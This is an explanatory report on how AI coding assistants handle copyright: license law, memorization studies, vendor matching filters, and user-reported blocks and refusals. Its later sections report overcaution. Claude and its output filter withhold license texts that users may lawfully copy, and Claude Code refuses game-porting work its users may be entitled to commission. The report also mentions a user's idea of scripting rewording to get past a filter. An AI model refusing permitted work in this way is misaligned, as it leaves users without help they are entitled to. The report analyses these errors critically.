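# Copyright caution and refusals in AI code generation

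## Why a coding assistant might withhold code on copyright grounds

AI coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini rely on large language models trained on text that includes publicly posted source code. Someone holds the copyright to most of that code, and a model can sometimes reproduce pieces of it. Vendors therefore add checks that block certain outputs, and the models sometimes refuse requests for code.

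Blocks and refusals are different events, though users often use the same word for both. In a block, separate software inspects what the model has written and stops or discards it. A refusal is the model's own statement that it will not do all or part of the task.

### What copyright covers in a program

Copyright needs no registration or notice. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, explains that programmers hold the copyright to their code as soon as they write it. From then on, only the copyright holder may copy, distribute or modify it. Sharing software that has no license is therefore illegal by default, even if its author has put it on a public website.

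Copyright protects code as written but not what the code does. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Computer Programs* page lists ideas, program logic, algorithms, systems and methods among the things copyright does not cover. The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for federal trials in the western United States, likewise limits copyright to the expression of an idea or fact.

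Nobody owns merge sort, a method that splits a list in half, sorts each half and then interleaves the results, but a programmer can own the particular 40 lines they wrote to carry it out, including the names, layout and comments. Two people who implement merge sort separately may well produce similar lines without copying each other, since there are few sensible ways to write some of them. Courts apply their own tests to decide how much similarity amounts to infringement.

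### Open-source licenses as conditional permission

An open-source license lifts the default prohibition for anyone who follows its terms. Blue Oak Council's *Open Software Licensing Primer* quotes the grant in the Apache License 2.0, which opens with "Subject to the terms and conditions of this License" before giving permission to reproduce, modify and distribute the work.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a programmer had published code under an open-source license called the Artistic License, and the defendant put the code into a commercial product without complying with the license (Creative Commons, *Jacobsen v Katzer*). The trial court saw no copyright claim because it read the license as unlimited in scope. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, an American appeals court, disagreed and held that the restrictions were conditions of the permission. If the user violates the conditions, "the licence disappears"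 (SCL, *Open Source Enforceability Ruling*, 2008). The user is then copying without permission, so the owner can sue for copyright infringement, with its remedies, as well as for breach of contract (Law Journal Newsletters, 2009). It did not matter that the code was free of charge, because the court recognized interests other than payment, such as telling later users which project the software came from and keeping the license attached to the work (Stanford CIS, 2008).

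According to Crowell & Moring's *In Rare Copyright Decision, Federal Circuit Affirms Enforceability of Open Source License* (2008), the appeals court sent the programmer's request for a preliminary injunction back to the trial court, rather than granting it, for findings on how likely the claim was to succeed.

The conditions vary by license. Permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow reuse in closed commercial products. The Linux Foundation's *LF Live Mentorship Series Open Source Licensing* (2021) describes the main responsibility under them as passing on the license and copyright notice with the software, and the MIT license requires the notice in "all copies or substantial portions" of it. Copyleft licenses are stricter, and the best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a work derived from GPL code to offer that work under the GPL too,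 with its source code. The purpose, according to the Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance*, is to prevent "proprietary enhancements to copylefted programs".

### License contamination

License contamination happens when code enters a project that does not meet, or does not want, the obligations that come with that code. In a hypothetical case, a programmer publishes a small library, Larksort, under the GPL, and a company sells a payroll program that it ships only in compiled form. One of the company's developers accepts a suggestion from an AI assistant, which adds 40 lines of Larksort to the payroll program without the author's name or license.

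The copyleft condition applies to distribution, so it has no effect while the program stays inside the company. Once customers receive copies, the company is distributing the Larksort author's expression without meeting the license terms. The author could demand that it stop, and could ask a court for an injunction and damages over the copies already sold. The company would still lack a license even though nobody there knew where the lines came from.

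The payroll program does not automatically become GPL software, so the company has to choose a remedy. It could remove the 40 lines, write a replacement from a description of what the function does, and ship an update. It could publish the program's source under the GPL, which would mean giving away what it sells. Or it could try to buy a separate license from the author. Moving the function into its own library file would probably not satisfy the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the license. Its *The most frequently asked frequently asked questions* treats linking GPL code with other modules, statically or dynamically, as making a combined work, though this is the foundation's view and not a court ruling.

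If Larksort had carried the MIT license, adding a notice would have made future copies compliant. The same 40 lines can require a company to add a text file or rewrite the code, depending on the license, which the assistant's suggestion did not include.

The author may be more likely to act if the company is still distributing the code. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which has long enforced the GPL, says that violators are almost always still distributing the software and that it rarely pursues a one-time lapse with much tenacity. The invented company is still distributing the code because its payroll program is on sale. But it differs from the Conservancy's typical violator, which obtained the GPL program lawfully and knew it had it.

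### How a model comes to contain other people's code

A trained model is a large, fixed set of numbers called weights. For any given text, the weights determine the probability of every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The weights get their values during training, when the developer's software runs through billions of passages and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

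Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that training does not produce a database of files. Even the people who build a model typically cannot say where in the weights a given passage lies. For most passages, the model spreads probability over many plausible continuations. For some, it assigns high probability at every step to the token that appeared in training, and so reproduces the passage. This memorization varies greatly between works. From a short snippet of the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for download, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The same procedure applied to *Sandman Slim*, a novel that was also in the training data, yielded nothing close to its text.

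One well-established cause of the unevenness is repetition, because each additional copy of a passage in the training data pushes the model's weights in the same direction. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* by giving the GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checking whether they produced the exact next 50 tokens. The share of passages reproduced rose by a roughly equal amount each time the number of copies doubled. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but they did reproduce some. A model ten times larger also reproduced 19 percentage points more, and lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the largest model's share from 33% to 65%. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text, so these percentages are evidence of a trend but not a good estimate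 of the overall rate.

Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, a similar family of models trained on different data, to test whether a good model could simply guess predictable text. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still lists repetition among the strongest factors.

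Copilot also tended to recite code that appears in many places. GitHub (2021) examined the Python suggestions that Copilot made to employees during an internal trial and identified 41 "recitations", which quoted specific existing code at some length. All 41 matched code found in at least ten different files, and 35 matched code found in more than a hundred. Copilot once suggested starting an empty file with the text of the GPL, which had occurred more than 700,000 times in training.

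Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, found a similar link in a newer open model, OLMo-3-32B. Python functions that the model reproduced almost word for word had on average 4.76 close textual duplicates in the training data, against 0.22 for functions it did not reproduce. The study also suggests that not every match is a copy. The researchers compared the model before and after a training stage that included one collection of Python code. The model completed 1.6% of the sampled functions almost verbatim after that stage, but it had already completed 1.2% before it. Either near-identical code had appeared in its earlier training, or the functions were boilerplate that a competent model would write anyway.

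The text that code models are most prone to memorizing includes license notices, which few people mind seeing copied. These notices are common because the licenses require them. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, a 2023 study of several code models, found that they memorized license text and blocks of stored data at a higher rate than program logic. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023), 277 of 381 memorized snippets contained documentation such as license information, and 239 contained code logic (some contained both).

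### Five forms of caution

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for "the sorting routine from Larksort", which the model has memorized. The request can end in five ways, depending on the product and its settings.

A matching filter, software that compares generated text with an index of existing text, may discard code before the developer sees it. GitHub says that Copilot, for example, checks its suggestions for matches with public code and that matches "are discarded or suggested with a code reference", depending on a setting that the user or the user's organization controls. If the setting disallows matches, a developer who starts typing the Larksort routine in an editor gets no suggestion, or a different one, and cannot tell that a match was discarded.

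In a chat or through a programming interface, the block is more abrupt. The routine begins to appear, and after some lines the response ends in an error. Google returns the stop code RECITATION, which Google Cloud defines as a response "flagged for unauthorized citations". Anthropic returns a message that a content filtering policy has blocked the output. Anthropic says in *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* that these errors generally arise from efforts to keep Claude from replicating existing material, and that they do not reflect a judgment about whether the content is proper. The page calls these errors refusals, though they are blocks in the sense used here.

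The model may also reply that it cannot reproduce Larksort's code because the code is under copyright, and offer to write a new merge sort. It can give this reply without comparing anything with an index, so it can refuse to recite code that it could not have recited anyway. The stated reason may also be legally wrong. The GPL lets anyone copy the routine under its conditions, so a developer who intends to meet them needs no further permission from the author.

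Less visibly, the model may supply something else, such as a shortened version, a prose description, or a routine with different names and structure. If the model built the routine from the idea of merge sort, copyright has no bearing on it. If the new code follows the original line by line, changing the names may not help, since Lemley and Cooper note that infringement does not require identical duplication. It can be hard to tell which has happened. Meeus and colleagues ran generated functions alongside the originals from the training data and looked for matching behavior that the model had not produced before training on that data. Text comparison missed 92.2% of these cases. In one, the model had reproduced a function's fixed values for particular cities inside entirely restructured code. Meeus and colleagues regard such leaks as violations of the owner's intellectual property. But the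 Copyright Office lists program logic on its own as outside copyright, so many of these cases might raise a question of trade secrets rather than infringement.

Finally, the assistant can deliver the routine with a warning or a citation. Software can do this through code referencing, which means looking up where matching public code appears and under which license. Copilot records the addresses of the matching files and the name of the license, if it found one, and the developer decides whether to credit the source, comply with the license or delete the code. The payroll company would learn that the lines are GPL code before shipping them. A citation the model writes without this lookup is less dependable. *CodeGenLink* (2025), which describes a tool for tracing generated code, warns that few of the links a language model offers are likely to be the true origin.

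One product can combine several of these. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that Copilot's autonomous agent does not support the setting that blocks matches. If an organization turns that setting on, Copilot silently discards matching suggestions in the editor, but the agent still writes matching code and highlights it in a log.

### The two errors

Any form of caution can fail by letting through copying that it should have stopped. The Larksort lines then reach the payroll program, the author loses control over the terms on which others use the work, and the company takes on an obligation it does not know about. Caution can also fail through a false block, which stops or refuses help that would have infringed nobody's rights.

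The Larksort request shows why avoiding both is difficult. If the user maintains Larksort, works on another GPL program, or only wants to study the routine, copying it is lawful and withholding it is a false block. If the user works for the payroll company and plans to ship the code, withholding it prevents an infringement. The 40 lines are the same in every case, so a filter that compares text can't tell these cases apart, and a model can do so only from what the user has mentioned.

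License files are an extreme case because developers comply by copying the text exactly. In *How to turn this off?*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, a developer complained of repeated content-filter blocks and attached a LICENSE.txt file as an example of what the agent had been trying to write. The developer was told that Cursor could not turn off the filter because the model provider applies it. Anthropic acknowledges that some users get its content-filter errors without intending to copy anything.

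Neither error is easy to count. A copied function goes unnoticed until somebody compares the product with the original, which is hard for customers who receive only compiled code. When a filter discards a suggestion before the developer sees it, the developer has nothing to report.

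## How filters detect copied code and how often they fire

GitHub describes Copilot's matching filter in enough detail for a reader to trace how it checks a suggestion. Google, Anthropic and Amazon focus more on what a developer sees after a match than on how they detect copying. All four vendors describe how their filters should work but say very little about how well they work.

### Copilot's matching filter

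While a developer types, Copilot gathers text from the open file and related files and sends it to a language model. The response comes back through a proxy, a server that GitHub runs between the editor and the model. *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, a guide by Ryan Salva, GitHub's vice president of product, lists five things checked for there: offensive language, text unrelated to programming, obvious bugs and security flaws, identifiers such as email addresses and passwords, and matches with public code. Copilot truncates or discards a response that fails any of these checks. A suggestion may therefore vanish because it contained a password, which would probably look the same to the developer as a copyright block.

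When the public-code check is on, the filter strips all whitespace from the suggestion and looks for the remaining text in an index of public code on GitHub. If it finds a match, Copilot drops the suggestion and moves on to the next candidate in its queue. The check has to be quick because the developer is waiting, and GitHub says it has only 10 to 20 milliseconds to search billions of files.

GitHub's accounts differ on how the filter treats short suggestions. According to its current documentation, the filter compares a suggestion together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, so a one-line completion can match because of the lines around it. Salva's guide, which is undated and appears to be older, says the filter checks only suggestions longer than about 150 characters, which would mean it skips most one-line completions. The current documentation probably describes the present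 product more accurately.

Individual subscribers choose between two settings, Allow and Block. Under Block, GitHub withholds matches and near matches, but it does not define what counts as near.

Copilot customers have been able to block matching code since 2022, according to ITPro's *GitHub debuts Copilot tool making it easier to give credit to developers*. GitHub added code referencing later, after Salva had acknowledged that blocking did not suit every use.

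### A short function, step by step

FizzBuzz is a common beginner's exercise. The program counts upward and prints "Fizz" in place of multiples of three, "Buzz" in place of multiples of five, and "FizzBuzz" for numbers that are both. GitHub recommends it for testing whether code referencing works, since Copilot will typically suggest a common version that matches public code. In Python it might look like this:

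```python
def fizzbuzz(n):
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        if i % 3 == 0 and i % 5 == 0:
            print('FizzBuzz')
        elif i % 3 == 0:
            print('Fizz')
        elif i % 5 == 0:
            print('Buzz')
        else:
            print(i)
```

The developer types the first line of a function and the model writes the other nine. The function is about 250 characters long. The filter removes the whitespace, leaving a 130-character string that begins `deffizzbuzz(n):foriinrange(1,n+1):`, and searches the index for that string.

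GitHub's documentation includes a sample log for a loop almost identical to this one. It lists two matching files, one under the MIT license and one marked NOASSERTION, which means that GitHub found no license. The matched extracts start at different places, one of them in the middle of a line, so the filter evidently compares stretches of text and does not require a whole function to match. Without whitespace, each extract is about 90 characters long, so either GitHub does not apply a 150-character minimum to the stripped text, or the log shows only part of each match.

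Under Block, the developer never sees this version. Copilot tries its next candidate, which could easily match some other file because the exercise is so familiar. Under Allow, the suggestion appears as usual. If the developer accepts it, the editor's log records the matches, the time, and where the code went. In Copilot Chat, the response includes a link to a similar list of matches.

The developer still has to interpret the list. An MIT license requires a notice. NOASSERTION is stricter, though it looks harmless, because by default code without a license cannot legally be copied. Another of GitHub's sample logs matches a JavaScript FizzBuzz to a file under GPL-3.0. There are few sensible ways to write FizzBuzz, so it is doubtful that any of these authors could claim the loop as their own expression, but a cautious company might still take the match as a warning of license contamination.

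The list also doesn't show where the model learned the code. GitHub found that matches often appear in dozens or hundreds of repositories (each a project's collection of files), sometimes under conflicting licenses. It also cites a study of Python code in which many matches were too generic to trace to an original.

Exact matching generally misses altered copies. If the model had named its loop variable `number` instead of `i`, the stripped text would have differed on almost every important line.

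### What Copilot does not check

The index covers only public GitHub repositories, not private ones or code published elsewhere. The models' training data is broader. Salva describes it as text and code from publicly available sources, including public GitHub repositories. If Larksort, the invented GPL library, had appeared only on a personal website, a model could have memorized its sorting routine and the filter would find no match.

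GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so it can lack recent code and code from repositories deleted before the last refresh. It can also contain code that has since moved or disappeared, so a developer may get a reference to a file that is no longer there.

Copilot's code referencing in the editor checks only the suggestions that a developer accepts, not code the developer wrote or suggestions the developer changed. The log is therefore a partial record of what Copilot contributed to a file, and a file with an empty log may still contain public code.

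Copilot's autonomous agent is not the only product without a block mode. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents lists three products that may produce matching or nearly matching code even when the customer has chosen Block:

- Copilot cloud agent, which works in the background and links to matches in its session logs.
- Copilot CLI, which edits files and runs commands from a terminal. The card mentions no references for it.
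- GitHub Spark, which builds web applications from descriptions in plain language. It gives no references to the original source.

GitHub's desktop Copilot app runs on the CLI and probably has the same gap, although the card does not list it separately.

When an organization chooses Block, the check is strictest on inline suggestions, which a developer reads and accepts one at a time, and weaker or absent on tools that can write many files before anyone looks at them.

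### Google's citations and the RECITATION code

Google's coding assistant, Gemini Code Assist, relies mainly on citations. According to Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works*, the assistant provides a citation when it quotes at length from existing open-source code, and the citation may name a license. Developers can change a setting in the VS Code editor to prevent suggestions that match cited sources, which is roughly equivalent to Copilot's choice between Allow and Block. Google does not define "at length" or describe the collection of text it searches.

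A citation may also lead to the wrong source. Google's *Generative Code Assistance*, a help page for several experimental coding features, explains that when the same content appears on several web pages, Google tries to point to "a popular source", which may not be the original. If a well-known project had copied Larksort and dropped the GPL notice, a citation to that project could give the payroll company the wrong license. Google leaves license compliance to the user.

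Companies that build their own tools on Gemini send it requests through its API, and each response includes a code for why the model stopped. STOP means that it reached a natural end, and MAX_TOKENS that it hit a length limit. Google defines RECITATION as a stop "because the content potentially contains copyright violations", so the code marks only a suspected violation. Elsewhere, Google Cloud describes the same code as a flag for unauthorized citations and does not mention copyright. The code alone does not identify the matching text or its license, so a program cannot use it to decide whether the user had permission to copy.

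### Anthropic's output filter

Anthropic justifies its efforts to prevent replication by saying that Claude's purpose is to generate new content, not to reproduce what already exists. As stated, this aim is broader than preventing copyright infringement, because it also covers the text of the MIT license and a file that the user wrote last year. Anthropic separately prohibits uses that infringe intellectual property, but its explanation of the filter does not depend on whether the user has the right to copy.

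Anthropic may warn people who try to extract copyrighted content, and may suspend or terminate their accounts for repeat violations. People who trigger the filter by accident receive the same error message.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, retries some requests that the filter blocks. Claude can begin a response with reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before it writes text for the user or issues a tool call, an instruction to do something such as edit a file. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code errors, the program re-sends the request once if the filter stops the response before Claude has finished thinking or started any text or tool call. If the filter also stops the second attempt, the developer sees "Output blocked by content filtering policy".

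This retry is unlikely to recover much blocked code. Code that copies an existing file would usually appear in the text or the tool call, and by then the retry rule no longer applies. By contrast, Claude Code retries up to ten times after temporary faults such as an overloaded server. It still avoids re-running a response that has already completed a tool call, because that could repeat the action. Anthropic does not say whether the same concern explains the limit on retries after a content block.

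Anthropic advises developers to rephrase their last message, take a different approach, or return to a checkpoint before the turn that triggered the block. It does not offer a way to see which passage matched or what it matched. The error therefore doesn't help developers comply with a license, and they have to guess which part of the request to change to avoid the block.

Claude Code displays a different message when a request triggers a check under Anthropic's usage policy. That check examines the whole conversation, whereas the content filter stops output that Claude is already generating. Even so, the number of content-filter errors would only roughly measure copyright blocks. Anthropic says these errors "generally" arise from its efforts to prevent replication, so some may have other causes.

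### Amazon's reference tracker

Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, has a reference tracker that logs suggestions similar to publicly available code, with information about the source. Kiro's *Code references*, updated in August 2026, describes the feature as off by default. Users turn it on by ticking "Allow Kiro to generate code with references". In companies, an administrator can turn such suggestions off for all employees, who cannot override that choice.

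It is not entirely clear what happens to a matching suggestion when the feature is off. The wording of the checkbox implies that Kiro withholds it, which would make the default a silent filter much like Copilot's Block. But Kiro describes the administrator's version of the setting as adding information about the source, so turning it off might remove only that information and leave the code.

The documentation for Amazon's earlier assistant, Amazon Q Developer, supports the first interpretation. AWS's *Using code references* explains that Q Developer cannot show references in Lambda, an Amazon service for running small programs, and omits suggestions that would need them. In most editors, however, Q Developer shows references by default. If Kiro treats matches the same way, a developer who switches from Q Developer will go from seeing labeled matches to seeing none, unless they change the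 setting.

Amazon describes a reference as information about the source that Kiro "used to generate a recommendation". A similarity check can't establish that a source was used, because the model keeps no record of which training file contributed to a passage, and several files may contain the same text. Salva instead assumes that Copilot's model always synthesizes its suggestions, which may match public code by coincidence. A match could arise either way, and for something like FizzBuzz it may be impossible to tell which happened.

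### GitHub's 2021 study

GitHub's count of copying early in Copilot's development, which found 41 recitations, is the most detailed from any of these vendors. GitHub began with 453,780 Python suggestions from a trial with nearly 300 employees. The suggestions came from 396 "user weeks", meaning calendar weeks in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

An automatic search first found the suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with Copilot's training code. GitHub counted each name, number and punctuation mark as a word and ignored whitespace. An average line of code has about ten words by this count, so the threshold was around six lines. Code already in the developer's file counted toward the total if the overlap extended into it. The FizzBuzz function above has 73 words, so it is long enough for the search to flag.

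The search flagged 473 suggestions, about 0.1% of the total, and people sorted them by hand. They set aside 288 as near repeats of other flagged cases, such as when a developer typed a comment and Copilot offered almost the same suggestion. Of the remaining 185, they excluded 144 that did not look like quotation. These were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or common ways of doing a task that leaves little choice. That left 41 recitations, or about one every ten user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of one every seven to one every thirteen.

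The people who did the sorting had to use judgment, and they reported uncertainty in 34 cases. GitHub published the matched text so that others could sort it differently.

The study also contains the closest thing to a published false-alarm rate for this kind of filter. The automatic search flagged slightly more than one suggestion per user week, counting repeats because a developer would see each one. About 17% of those were recitations. If Copilot had blocked everything the search flagged, roughly five of every six blocks would have removed a list, a repetitive sequence or a standard piece of code. Fewer than 17% of the blocks might have prevented an infringement, since the recitations included the text of the GPL, which developers are supposed to copy exactly. The current filter uses a different threshold and index, so its false-alarm rate may be higher or lower.

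Recitations clustered in generic contexts, especially in empty or nearly empty files. These files give the model little to adapt to, so it is likely to continue with a passage that appeared hundreds of times in its training data. One suggestion came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class, which various people had uploaded in slightly different forms. By the time GitHub published the study, it had changed Copilot to require a minimum amount of content in a file before making suggestions, which would have prevented some of the recitations without a filter on the output.

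The trial covered only Python and an early version of Copilot. The participants were developers at GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, and some of them used Python only part of the time. People who start many small scripts would probably have seen more recitation than people who maintain large programs.

### What "less than one percent" measures

GitHub currently says that matches to public code typically occur in less than 1% of Copilot suggestions. It gave the same figure when it announced code referencing, crediting it to "previous research", while Salva's guide puts the share at about 1%. None of these accounts gives the date of the research, the number of suggestions or the programming languages involved.

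The figure neither confirms nor contradicts the 2021 result, because the two count different things:

| | 2021 study | Current figure |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Recitations, after people removed repeats, lists and standard code | Any match with public code |
| Compared with | Copilot's training code | An index of public GitHub repositories |
| Length | At least 60 "words" | A suggestion with about 150 characters of surrounding code |
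| Unit | Weeks in which a person used Copilot | Suggestions |
| Result | One every ten user weeks | Less than 1% |

GitHub's test treats a common version of FizzBuzz as a match, but the people who sorted the 2021 cases would probably have set it aside as standard code.

The 41 recitations amounted to about one in every 11,000 suggestions, whereas "less than one percent" could mean almost one in 100. Developers in the trial received an average of about 1,150 suggestions a week each, so a 1% rate would produce 11 or 12 matches a week. The real number could be far lower, because 1% is only an upper limit. Still, a rate below 1% could mean that a busy developer sees a match every day, though perhaps most would be trivial.

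Individual users' match rates can also differ greatly from the average. GitHub almost never sees a match in an existing application with plenty of surrounding code, but matches are far more common in an empty or nearly empty file. A student who starts a new exercise each evening is therefore likely to see matches much more often than an engineer fixing one large program.

The figure may not apply to other Copilot products, since GitHub gives it for inline suggestions in the editor. For chat on its website, GitHub says only that matches are infrequent, and its documentation for the cloud agent gives no rate. An agent building a new project has to create many files from scratch, and Copilot recited code most often in a similar situation in 2021. But an agent may have detailed instructions and the rest of the project to draw on, and newer models may behave differently.

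### Unpublished thresholds and error rates

Neither of GitHub's results is a block rate. Calculating one would require the number of suggestions Copilot checked with the setting on Block and the number it discarded, and GitHub's documentation includes neither. A match rate also does not measure how many copies the filter missed.

GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions describes adversarial tests, which use prompts designed to provoke bad output and cover risks including intellectual property. GitHub runs them when it updates the underlying model or significantly changes the sources of training data, and compares the results with the version already in use. The card does not report the results. A test of how often a model produces protected material also would not measure how often the filter discards harmless code.

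The other vendors' descriptions are even vaguer, and a developer cannot use them to predict whether a particular 40-line function will pass. Google cites code that it quotes "at length", Amazon refers to code that is "similar" to public code, and Anthropic's pages give no measure of length or similarity.

Outsiders could measure some misses by prompting an assistant for well-known public code and checking the output. False blocks are harder for them to measure, although Google's API and Claude Code return an error that a developer can record and report.

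## Legitimate programming help that was blocked or refused

Developers have posted some of their Claude and Gemini errors on public forums. The clearest false blocks involve license files, which developers are supposed to copy exactly. The GPL's opening lines let anyone copy and distribute the license word for word, "but changing it is not allowed".

### License files

In September 2025, mccoyb posted a log on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*. Claude Code was adding the license to a project and first tried to download it from the GNU website, where the Free Software Foundation publishes it. The download failed with status 429 (too many requests). Claude Code then began to write the file itself, but the attempt ended in an API error, "Output blocked by content filtering policy".

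The error had status 400 and the label "invalid_request_error", which normally indicate a fault in the request, but there was nothing wrong with this one. The request ID field, which a vendor could use to look up the event, was empty.

When mccoyb pasted the entire license into the prompt, Claude wrote the file. A filter that checks only output should have blocked this attempt too, because the finished file should have been the same. Anthropic may exempt text that the user has supplied, which would make sense for an agent that often edits existing files. But mccoyb described only this one workaround, and the second attempt may have succeeded for some other reason. A developer who has to find and copy the license has also already done most of the work of creating the file.

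Chris Drake, the Cursor user whose agent had been trying to write a LICENSE.txt file, got the same message in early 2026 while using Claude Opus 4.5. In Drake's thread, *How to turn this off?*, the error is marked as not retryable, and Drake complained that it halted the agent. The error occurred in several unrelated projects. Drake saw no pattern at first, but later noticed that the agent was always writing something it would have made more sense to copy. Drake did not name the license, but the file was 11.1 KB, almost exactly the size of the standard Apache 2.0 file.

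Drake suspected that Cursor was the source, reasoning that it made no sense for Anthropic to block the wording of a license. Cursor's staff confirmed that the error came from Anthropic and said they knew of no other users who had hit it unexpectedly. mccoyb had described the same error months earlier, but on another site and about another product.

Drake also considered writing a script that would detect a block and tell the agent to reword its output and try again. That might work for ordinary code, but rewording a license could change its legal terms, and the GPL forbids changes to its text. Anthropic's advice to rephrase the last message also helps little when the task is to produce an exact document.

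In May 2026, freedomben reported in *Tell HN* that Claude had failed to add the AGPLv3 to three projects. The AGPL is a version of the GPL that also covers software people use over a network. freedomben reproduced the failure four times in total, linked to two earlier reports, and began to suspect that Anthropic was doing it intentionally. The error quoted in the post came from the filter, and according to Anthropic's help page, these errors are not judgments about the content. The post, however, describes Claude as refusing and claiming that the license violates its content policy.

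Anthropic had published that explanation by July 2024, so the filter is older than all three reports. Drake's theory that someone had introduced a rule "in the last few days" is therefore probably wrong, although Anthropic could have made an existing filter stricter. freedomben also worried that Claude might one day refuse to work on AGPL code, but reported no case of this.

### The Sonnet 4.6 license test

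In June 2026 the Reddit user Consistent-Aspect979 tested which licenses Claude would write. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses* reproduces the opening of the user's post. The user had been trying to put code on GitHub under the AGPL and concluded that Anthropic "may block" licenses that prevent commercial use.

*Anthropic Blocks Claude from Outputting GPL, Apache, 7 Other Licenses*, a machine-written article from gentic.news, describes a test in which a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its medium reasoning setting, to output the exact text of 13 licenses. Claude withheld eight and reproduced five. The word counts below are approximate and refer to the standard texts.

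| License | Result | Type | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-3.0 | Withheld | Copyleft | 5,600 |
| AGPL-3.0 | Withheld | Copyleft | 5,500 |
| SSPL | Withheld | Copyleft-style, with added conditions for hosted services | 5,000 |
| LGPL-2.1 | Withheld | Copyleft, with more freedom to link | 4,400 |
| MPL-2.0 | Withheld | Copyleft for individual files | 2,500 |
| EPL-2.0 | Withheld | Limited copyleft | 2,100 |
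| Apache 2.0 | Withheld | Permissive | 1,600 |
| BSL (Business Source License) | Withheld | Restricts production use for a set period | 600 |
| BSD-3 | Reproduced | Permissive | 220 |
| Unlicense | Reproduced | Gives up copyright | 200 |
| BSD-2 | Reproduced | Permissive | 190 |
| MIT | Reproduced | Permissive | 170 |
| WTFPL | Reproduced | Permissive | 75 |

The user's explanation does not fit these results, because the GPL, the AGPL and Apache 2.0 all allow commercial use. Hostility to copyleft would be a better explanation, but Apache 2.0 is not a copyleft license. gentic.news makes the explanation fit by wrongly listing it as one. The site also suggests that Anthropic fears becoming bound by any license that Claude prints, but it offers no evidence for this, and printing a license does not mean accepting it.

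Claude reproduced every license of about 220 words or fewer and withheld every license of about 600 or more. This split by length also fits Anthropic's stated aim of preventing replication, because a long exact passage is stronger evidence of copying than a short one.

The evidence that length, rather than copyleft, is the explanation depends heavily on Apache 2.0, the only license in the test that is both long and permissive. None of the 13 licenses is both short and copyleft, so the test lacks the other useful comparison. gentic.news takes "BSL" to mean the Business Source License, but it may mean the Boost Software License, which commonly has the same abbreviation and is permissive and only a little over 200 words long. If the user tested Boost, neither explanation would account for that result.

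Someone replying to mccoyb suggested a third possibility, that Anthropic blocks license text so that a company doesn't accidentally relicense its product by overlooking what Claude Code has written. Another person in the thread had seen Claude Code try to put an MIT license on a proprietary project. But a safeguard against that mistake would presumably block the MIT license, which is one of the easiest to add by accident, and Sonnet 4.6 reproduced it.

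In the Reddit test, Claude itself refused, with messages such as "I'm not able to reproduce the full license text verbatim", whereas the earlier reports involved errors from the filter. Claude probably could have reproduced the license, since few texts appear in training data as often as the GPL. It may have learned in training to avoid long exact passages of any kind, in which case the filter played no part.

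The user blamed "system reminders", meaning instructions that Anthropic's software adds to a conversation, and believed crude pattern matching triggered them. If so, software flagged the request and the model then wrote the refusal. The quoted replies do not show whether this happened, but gentic.news states as fact that Anthropic's filter uses pattern matching.

gentic.news mentions 12 shared conversations as evidence for the 13 results, so the user seems to have tried most licenses only once. Models often answer the same request differently on different attempts, and a few repetitions could have moved a license from one group to the other.

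### Refusals to recreate games

A vendor can also cause refusals by adding a rule to its model's instructions. Around October 27, 2026, Anthropic's servers began sending Claude Code such a rule about games. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) reprints the text, which a YouTuber had posted. The rule allows Claude to build original games, new entries in an established genre, and games that use designs and assets the user supplies, but not "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under a new name. According to the YouTuber, users had no setting to turn the rule off.

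Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the change on October 30. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt on Opus 5.5 because using Claude to infringe intellectual property is against its policy. Claude reads the two sentences along with the user's request and judges whether they apply. This makes the change different from a filter, although Leong's article also calls it one. Claude can refuse before writing any code, and it can consider what the user says about who owns the game.

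Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that Claude was refusing to work on developers' own projects. Some game developers did have reason to want a rule against cloning. The article describes a flood of cloned titles, as well as scammers who threaten to turn a developer's demo into a complete game before the original comes out.

*Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a developer, the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalized digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Claude Code refused to continue this work, citing an instruction against reproducing games. Anthropic's support bot told the developer that the policy covered all customers without exception. The developer appealed and asked Anthropic for a way to verify professionals.

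It is unclear whether this was a false refusal. If the clients hold the rights to the game, Claude refused work they were entitled to commission. One commenter objected that if they do not, the work is no different from any other reverse-engineered port. Buying a board game does not transfer its copyright. However, copyright does not cover a game's system of play, so a digital version with new artwork and new rules text might be lawful without permission, while one that reproduces the original map and rulebook would probably need it.

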